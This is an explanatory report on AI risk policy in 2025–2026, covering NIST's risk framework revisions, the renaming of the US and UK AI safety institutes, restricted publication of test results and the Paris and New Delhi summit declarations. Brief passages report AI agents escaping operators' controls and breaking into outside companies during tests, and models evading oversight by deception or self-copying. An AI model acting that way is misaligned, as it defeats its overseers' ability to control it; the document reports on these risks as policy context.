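An owner who has worked through the decision rule can publish the evidence behind it, including what the testers observed and how often, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and what happened with the safeguards off. The owner can also publish its assumptions about the size of the loss, the cost of monitoring and the speed of progress. Critics could then challenge a particular number instead of guessing which criterion a category had failed, as OpenAI's critics had to do with persuasion.

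A named team or institution also needs to be responsible for the remaining risk, with a duty to keep monitoring it, access to the relevant data and the authority to reopen the decision. OpenAI partly met this condition for persuasion by naming the policies and investigations that would address it, though none of these involves testing a new model's abilities before release.

Finally, the owner should state in advance what would put the risk back on the list. The trigger could be a test score, a documented incident or a change in how people use the technology. For example, OpenAI could have promised to restore persuasion if a model beat professional campaigners in a controlled experiment. The results published in June 2026 would have met that condition.

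A removal should also have an expiry date, in case nobody runs the test that would set off the trigger. The doubling calculation gives a way to choose the date. If a capability is at one tenth of its threshold and might double every four months, it could reach the threshold in about 13 months. If safeguards take six months to build, the removal should lapse after about seven months unless a new test supports it.

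## How is the US government removing misinformation, diversity and climate from its AI risk guidance?

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to delete misinformation, diversity and climate from its AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026. The administration has moved faster elsewhere, rewriting the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, ending research grants on misinformation, and telling companies to keep ideology out of the language models they sell to the government.

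### From the revoked order to the Action Plan

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation did not withdraw NIST's guidance. NIST wrote the AI RMF under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and published it nine months before Biden signed his order. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document on chatbots and image generators, did come out of Biden's order (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*), but it too was still on NIST's website in June 2026.

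Three days after the revocation, Trump signed his own order, calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". WIRED reported that by March NIST had added similar language to the agreement signed by scientists working with its AI Safety Institute (since renamed). The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of these research partners. The new text asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*). WIRED also found that NIST had dropped a reference to tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

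Accounts differ on how sweeping the change was. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* says partners were instructed to remove every reference to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's account is narrower and closer to WIRED's original report. If Smith is right, partners could still study fairness, but NIST no longer asked for that expertise. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation, and that the president's directive raised questions about how the agency would study and evaluate powerful AI systems.

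On 23 July 2025, America's AI Action Plan instructed the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan lists about 90 federal actions meant to keep the United States ahead in AI.

The White House gave its reasons in the paragraph above that instruction. It wanted developers to build AI with freedom of speech in mind, without interference from government policy. It also wanted the AI the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". These reasons bear on misinformation and diversity but have no obvious connection with climate change. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House rejected "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle to building power plants and data centres.

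CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the plan's main items are only proposals, limited to the tools of the federal government. This does little to protect the AI RMF, because NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and the White House can direct it without a vote in Congress. CSET also found that the plan adopted many recommendations from a public consultation with more than 10,000 responses, but the White House did not cite any of them as a reason for the three deletions.

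### The order on "woke AI"

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, according to Michigan Public (2025). The order defines such bias to include diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), critical race theory and "transgenderism". Trump told an audience in Washington that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

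The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model should be truthful and historically accurate when asked for facts, and it should be neutral, meaning that its developer should not build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to ask vendors for their acceptable use rules, a description of the model, user instructions and a way to report answers that break the principles. OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It did not set a minimum neutrality score for models, so in practice vendors mostly have to disclose information.

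Even so, a company can lose a federal contract over ideological bias, whereas no company ever lost one because of the AI RMF alone. The administration therefore still recognises bias in AI as a risk, but it has changed which bias counts and given the new entry more force than the old one had. The Action Plan makes a similar addition for propaganda by directing NIST's AI centre to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. This is misinformation research, though it is not labelled as such.

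### What there is to delete

The AI RMF itself contains less about misinformation, diversity and climate than the instruction suggests. Most of the material is in the Generative AI Profile, which lists more than 200 suggested actions for twelve risks.

| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Not a risk of its own; harm to democratic participation is one of the examples of harm to society | "Information integrity", one of the twelve risks |
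| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Fairness as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI; a step for measuring bias; advice to use diverse teams | "Harmful bias and homogenization", one of the twelve risks |
| Climate change | No separate entry; the environment and the planet are among the things AI can harm; a step for assessing environmental impact | "Environmental impacts", one of the twelve risks |

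How much NIST has to cut from the AI RMF depends on how it reads the instruction. On a literal reading, the instruction most clearly targets a passage that prioritises "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. NIST could delete that passage and keep the measurement of bias. On a broad reading, NIST would also have to remove fairness from its list of characteristics, along with the warning by NIST (2023) that uncontrolled AI can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". It would also have to rewrite the executive summary, which treats social responsibility and sustainability as core concepts of responsible AI. The summary takes its definitions of both from international standards, and NIST has promised to keep the framework aligned with those standards.

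It is also unclear whether the instruction covers the Generative AI Profile. The White House named only the AI RMF, and the profile is a separate publication, though its full title presents it as part of the framework. If NIST does not revise the profile, most of the text on misinformation will remain.

The profile defines the information integrity risk partly as a lower barrier to large-scale disinformation campaigns. One of its examples is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online in 2023 and briefly moved the stock market. For harmful bias, NIST recommends measuring how well a system performs for different demographic groups. For the environment, it recommends estimating the energy and water used to train and run a model, and checking whether carbon offsets work. If NIST removed these passages, companies would lose a free checklist that they can show to customers,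 auditors and their own boards.

Removing these topics from NIST's guidance would affect some risks more than others. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants would still have to avoid illegal discrimination, because fair-lending law applies whether or not NIST mentions it. Federal law gives much less support to an employee who wants to check whether a chatbot spreads fabricated news, or how much water a data centre uses. The NIST document may be that employee's best available argument for spending money on the work.

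NIST was selective about which risks it listed in the profile. According to Miller, it mostly kept to current risks and relied on the "existing empirical evidence base", because speculative risks are hard to estimate. It declined requests from several groups to add harm to workers and the labour market. The White House has not published any evidence that the three risks are smaller than NIST thought.

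### A revision still in progress

In August 2026, NIST's website still carried version 1.0, with a notice that the agency was revising it and that the White House had instructed the agency to remove the references. The notice gave no date.

By early December, more than 16 months had passed since the Action Plan. NIST took 18 months to develop the original framework, with contributions from more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Deleting only the references themselves should take an editor a few days, so NIST may be planning a larger revision or may have given the task low priority.

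The government has made progress on other parts of the plan. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that by late 2026 NIST and two security agencies had issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. In April 2026 NIST also proposed a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that would build on the AI RMF, so it evidently expects the framework to last. But it may have to change the framework's title, since a recent executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in official documents that are not statutes.

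In January 2025, NIST's main page on the framework directed readers to a State Department guide on managing AI risks to human rights (NIST, 2025). By June 2026, the page had already stopped mentioning the guide.

The uncertainty matters to companies that have built their internal rules on the AI RMF. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* singles out those whose contracts require them to follow the framework. A deletion by NIST could change a company's duties to its customer if the contract refers to the current version, but the old duties remain if it names version 1.0. Some state laws also cite the framework, which gives its wording further legal weight.

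Ten industry associations had already written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 February 2026, asking him to preserve the "core structure and functions" of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The signatories listed in BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026) represent bankers, carmakers, software companies, broadcasters and telecoms firms, among others. They called the framework the "cornerstone of trustworthy AI development", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), and valued it as a common language across industries and countries. Their members had also invested heavily in applying it.

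The industry associations' letter supported keeping the framework but did not defend the three subjects. The associations assumed that Commerce would make "targeted modifications" to fit the administration's agenda. They used structure and functions to mean the framework's general method, in which an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies them, measures them and acts on them. NIST could keep that whole method and still delete bias and environmental impact from the things to be measured.

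### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

The government has gone further in changing the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, because OMB can bind agencies with a memo. OMB's March 2024 memo, issued under Biden, created a category of "rights-impacting" AI for systems that affect matters such as people's benefits, jobs or freedom. The April 2025 memo that replaced it merged this category with a separate one for safety risks to form a single "high-impact" category. In the Action Plan, the White House described the change as "reducing onerous rules".

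| Protection | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Impact assessment, with a specific check for unfair effects on different groups | Impact assessment, covering effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Discrimination by the system | Agency must look for it, reduce it and keep monitoring for it | No separate duty; agency monitors for adverse effects in general |
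| Consultation | Communities that the system affects, including underserved ones | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| Human review and appeal | Required, where practicable | Required, where appropriate |
| Right to opt out in favour of a human | Required, where practicable | Dropped |
| If an agency cannot comply | Stop using the system, unless it has a waiver or extension | Stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |

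An agency still has to test a high-impact system before using it, consider civil rights, train its staff and give people a way to challenge a decision. But OMB removed the language about equity and the duties that went with it, in particular the duty to look for discrimination by the system even when nobody has complained.

This omission matters because AI often discriminates without anyone intending it. For example, a system that learns from past hiring decisions can reproduce a preference for men even if its designers never mentioned sex. NIST says in the AI RMF that harmful bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. The reference to civil rights in the 2025 memo could cover such cases. But later in April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the legal term for a policy that harms one group more than another, even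 without proof of intent. An agency that follows both documents has little reason to look for unintended discrimination, the kind AI is most likely to cause.

### Cancelled grants and withdrawn school guidance

The administration has also cut research that could supply evidence about these risks. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. It ended 402 grants that day, including some on misinformation and diversity. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, said this saved $233 million. By early May the NSF had ended more than 1,000 grants.

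Those totals overstate the loss to misinformation research, since many of the grants were unrelated to it. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the administration had cancelled scores of grants for studying online misinformation. In June, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order requiring the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to the University of California.

The cuts make the deletion from the AI RMF harder to reverse. NIST relied on published evidence when it chose the risks for its 2024 profile. If fewer researchers study how AI-generated falsehoods spread, a future government that wants to list the risk again will have fewer recent studies to cite.

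In December 2026 the Department of Education also rescinded more than 100 guidance documents, including a 2024 document on AI bias in schools, according to Education Week's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026). The department's civil rights office had used the document to describe complaints it might investigate, such as one about an AI app that gave families incoherent translations and another about grading software that gave worse feedback to pupils who were learning English or had disabilities. The document remains online with a notice that the department has rescinded it.

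Unlike the White House in the Action Plan, the department questioned the evidence behind the guidance. It called the scenarios "highly speculative", noted that not all of them came from real complaints, and accused the guidance's drafters of relying on "mostly agenda-driven activists". Punya Mishra, a professor at Arizona State University who studies AI bias in education, replied that some of the examples, including those on grading, are based on research.

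The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because few parents could find out that a school uses grading software or that other children get better feedback from it. The department also promised that the civil rights office would provide technical help if the problems arose. But the administration has cut that office's staff, closed most of its regional branches and begun to move most of its functions to the Justice Department.

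### The dispute over censorship and bias

The administration objects to the word "misinformation" because, it argues, officials have used it to suppress lawful opinions. On the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order that accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove speech it disliked, under the guise of fighting misinformation. The courts never settled whether that pressure was illegal. In the main case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled only that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

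The misinformation label has sometimes been applied wrongly. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. It changed the policy because the virus's origin was in dispute. If a federal document lists misinformation as a risk, a cautious company might train its chatbot to avoid such contested claims, even though following the document is voluntary. Because so many people use chatbots, this could narrow public debate without any law or court order.

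Critics reply that the administration is doing what it accuses others of. Brookings, a Washington think tank, likened the instruction to NIST and the purchasing rules to top-down censorship, since the government is deciding which subjects experts may name and which ideas may appear in the output of a contractor's model. The comparison is stronger for the purchasing rules, which put money at stake, than for the AI RMF, because governments routinely decide what their own guidance covers and companies can still manage any risk that NIST leaves out.

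The free-speech argument also justifies a smaller change than the one the White House ordered. People could recognise the Pentagon explosion as fake without taking a political side. NIST could limit the misinformation entry to forged evidence, impersonation and coordinated fake accounts, and leave out disputed opinions. Deleting every reference to misinformation removes the risk of censorship, but it also removes the protection against forgery.

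The administration has at least one good example of attention to diversity making AI less accurate. Its order on "woke AI" cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings because its developer had put representation ahead of accuracy. But AI can also be less accurate for minorities. In 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST tested face-recognition software and found that many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Such an error can lead to a wrongful arrest.

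Smith argues that work on AI bias is science, not ideology. The face-recognition results support her, because NIST obtained them by counting mistakes. Testers can also count errors like the image generator's. A framework concerned with accuracy would cover both kinds of error, and NIST's existing advice on harmful bias is broad enough to include them. The advice on diverse teams is easier to dispute because it is about whom an organisation should involve, not about measuring what its AI does.

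The case for deleting climate change is the weakest. Measuring a data centre's electricity and water use does not restrict anyone's speech or require a political opinion. Voluntary advice to estimate a model's energy use also cannot hold up a building permit, so the administration's broader complaint that climate policy slows construction does not apply to it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) observes that the United States already had little AI red tape to remove, compared with Europe.

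## Why were government AI safety institutes renamed, and did their work change?

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their public institutes that test AI models, and gave security a larger place in the institutes' mandates. Both institutes kept testing models for abilities that could help with cyber attacks or weapons, but the British institute dropped its focus on bias. The American institute changed less when it was renamed than it did a year later, when the White House restricted its public reports and took closer control of its staff.

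### The new names and the official reasons

An international network of institutes and a NIST consortium of companies and universities also dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute has since changed its name again.

| Body | Old name | New name | Date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Feb 2025 | Focus on serious risks with security implications |
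| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | End limits on innovators, keep AI secure |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Dec 2025 | Help the science of testing keep pace with AI |
| NIST consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | May 2026 | Expanded goals, including innovation and adoption |
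| American institute | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By mid-Oct 2026 | Presidential order to replace "AI" with "SI" |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first name change at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris AI summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks he had in mind, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle saying the institute's work "won't change".

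Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But when the government set up the institute in November 2023, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate, so the mandate narrowed even if the daily work stayed the same.

Kyle (2025) explained the decision more fully in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no survey. He also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. That rise is a good reason for more security work, but it doesn't make bias a smaller problem.

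Kyle argued that other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the challenge helps people develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI, whereas the institute examines the most advanced models, sometimes before the public can use them. If the institute does not look for bias at that stage, there may be no other British body that can.

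The American explanation was more political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute poorly, because it tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate.

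The second American renaming followed an executive order of late September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the order says "super intelligence" better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order did not change what the centre examines. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the order defines "super intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

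### What the British institute kept

The British government's institute kept working on at least one social risk, persuasion, after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of severe risks. The institute's researchers took part in the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 and 2026. The institute has also kept publishing on societal resilience, meaning how well people and institutions cope with the spread of AI.

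Work on models that might escape human control also continued. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included human oversight and control of capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

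The main additions were a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. It warned that security weaknesses in advanced models could themselves endanger the country. Kyle described the more limited purpose of assessing whether models' scientific abilities could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The partnership alone does not show that the institute began to promote military AI.

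The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which weakens Kyle's argument that one department could handle both security and bias. Its stated mission is still not limited to security. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes it as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

### What the American centre kept and lost

Much of the American institute's work carried over in June 2025. It would still evaluate models, develop voluntary guidelines and be the industry's main contact in government. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same". The Department of Commerce told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours risks that tests can already show over those that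 researchers only expect, although "such as" leaves the list open.

Commerce also gave CAISI tasks that have little to do with safety: comparing American AI with that of rival countries, searching foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last task could conflict with the others, because if CAISI finds a dangerous flaw in an American model, it may give a foreign government a reason to regulate that model.

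After the next renaming, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, kept this list of tasks almost word for word. The main difference is that "SI" replaces "AI".

CAISI kept testing models through spring 2026. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and agreed to help test AI that federal agencies buy, according to NIST. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre examine models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

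Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its Biden-era partnerships with companies to fit the new administration's priorities.

The centre's leadership was less stable. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed out Collin Burns in April 2026 after four days as director because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

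The centre receives $10 million a year, about what Congress allotted to the institute in 2024, so funding does not explain the difference between the two. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press, although most leading AI developers are American. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large company did not see it as a threat to innovation.

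### What stopped in June 2026

Soon after Trump signed an executive order on AI testing in June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The same people said the White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. The government continued to evaluate models internally.

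The halt on publishing research was meant to accompany the administration's work on a testing framework, but it continued after the administration finished the framework in August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

"Stopped" is slightly too strong, because officials allowed at least one exception. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre has also continued to publish guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring uplift, which is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

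The main loss is that outsiders can learn less about American models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could use such reports to check a company's claims against an independent result. Guidance on how to run a good test and assessments of Chinese competitors don't show how a particular American model performed.

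In October the White House moved to take closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

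Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without published results.

### The testing order and the unpublished framework

The June order on voluntary testing gave the government at most 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to CyberScoop. It gave companies considerable influence over which models the scheme would cover and ruled out mandatory licensing. It also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and had the National Security Agency help design the classified hacking tests.

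Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order a belated return to ideas in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. Federal interest in testing had returned, as he said, but Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, while the new one only asks for cooperation. Warner also worried that officials could use the arrangement to press companies into changing their products for partisan reasons.

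The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a common evaluation framework, as Portfolio's *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026) reported. Before that framework was in place, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Both companies later widened access. Officials evidently treated these models as serious risks even though testing was voluntary.

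On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document, say how it would score models, or give a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law. The case came amid allegations that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in early November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on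 AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A detailed hacking test could help an attacker, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But neither reason applies to a plain list of the risks the government tests for. If officials keep that list secret, they can remove a risk from it without anyone outside noticing.

### Which risks federal testing covers

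Officials and reporters have described a strong emphasis on cyber attacks and weapons. The table includes two measures from autumn 2026 that set priorities but do not test models. One is the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge signed by the heads of several AI companies and summarised in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The other is the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump gave 120 days to recommend policies.

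| Measure | Date | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's list of tasks | June 2025, almost unchanged in Nov 2026 | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons; hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI |
| Executive order on testing | June 2026 | Cyber |
| Testing framework | Aug 2026, unpublished | Hacking |
| White House Accord | Sept 2026 | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical threats, unauthorised access to technical systems |
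| Practices for incidents in training and testing | Oct 2026 | AI agents that act outside their instructions |
| Super Intelligence Force | Oct 2026 | Cyber, biosecurity |

The October practices address AI agents that escape their operators' controls, a risk that Commerce had not named in 2025. They advise companies to restart a training run or test only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies during tests.

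None of the measures, as described, mentions discrimination or privacy, and they cover persuasion only indirectly. CAISI may study "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of rival countries' AI, but nobody has told it to examine whether an American model could manipulate American voters. The persuasion experiments don't support that distinction, since leading American models were among the most persuasive tested.

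Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Even for the risks on the list, testing may be shallow. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said there is no standard way to test AI agents in real settings. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

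### The consortium and the international network

The renamed NIST consortium covers a wider range of harms than the testing scheme. It had grown to more than 280 organisations, and in May 2026 NIST divided the consortium's work among six task groups. One supports a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Another restarts the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. A third, on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", looks for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.

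NIST is thus studying misinformation while the White House has told it to delete the word from its AI Risk Management Framework. But the third group has a narrow purpose. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. This work would help an analyst misled by a chatbot more directly than a job applicant treated unfairly by an AI system.

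The consortium's new emphasis on adoption and on promoting American technology is a real change of purpose, but it is hard to say what earlier work the consortium gave up. NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The international network's stated aims changed more clearly. When ten governments and institutions launched it in November 2024, they said their institutes and offices existed to advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm, according to ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The UK government's later *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasises the science of measurement and public trust as a condition for adopting AI. Britain became the network's coordinator.

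Members have continued to meet. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul and a shared document on how to evaluate models well. Such a document can improve tests for any risk, but each government still decides which risks to test for.

### Whether "security" narrowed the work or saved it

Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a shift toward speed and global competition, and away from reducing long-term risk and holding developers accountable. His reading fits the extra tasks Commerce gave CAISI, the later concentration on hacking, and the British decision on bias. Many social harms, such as unintended discrimination, don't involve the kind of enemy that the word "security" suggests.

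MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the renamed institute as continuing its "core mission under a new name", and credits this to support from both parties and from industry. Trump could have closed the institute when he revoked Biden's AI order, but it kept testing models and signed agreements with three more companies. By mid-2026 officials were competing to control its work, which suggests they thought it was useful.

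The new name probably made it easier for the administration to keep a body created by its predecessor, though nobody can know whether the institute would have survived as the AI Safety Institute. But the name did little to protect the centre's public role. Once officials regarded advanced models as a security matter, they had a ready reason to keep the centre's results secret.

The British case shows that officials can keep working on a social risk as a security issue if they can link it to an adversary. Kyle promised to protect people from those who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which leaves room for research on persuasion. Bias is harder to describe in those terms, and the government dropped it. The American mandate shows the drawback of depending on such a link, because it covers foreign influence through a rival's chatbot but not the same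 influence through a domestic one.

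## Was safety sidelined at the 2025 Paris AI summit?

The declaration that governments signed in Paris on 11 February 2025 omitted their earlier warnings about catastrophic AI risk but kept a general reference to safety. It gave more space to jobs, energy use and unequal access to AI. A year later in New Delhi, governments including the United States, Britain and China endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

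### What governments signed

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), twenty-eight countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the problems to address, and called all these issues "critically important".

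In May 2024, ministers in Seoul described severe risk more precisely. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples: a model could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds.

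The Paris declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains no such thresholds. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress on AI safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore slightly overstates the change in saying that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The signatories still endorsed safety in general but no longer described the severe harms that safety work was supposed to prevent.

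The wording weakened further in New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of advanced AI and how to address them. In the corresponding sentence, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) calls it "important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". The remedies it mentions include voluntary, industry-led measures.

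| Summit | Risks named | Main commitments | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cyber and biotechnology; disinformation; bias; privacy | Identify shared risks, develop national policies, support a research network | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; environmental footprint | Propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris; cooperate on testing | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China |
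| Paris, Feb 2025 | Information integrity; market concentration; digital divides; effects on work; energy use | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on jobs and energy | 58 countries at first, 61 later, with the EU and African Union Commission; China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | None described as a risk; growing demand for energy and natural resources | None binding; participants took note of voluntary charters and platforms | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

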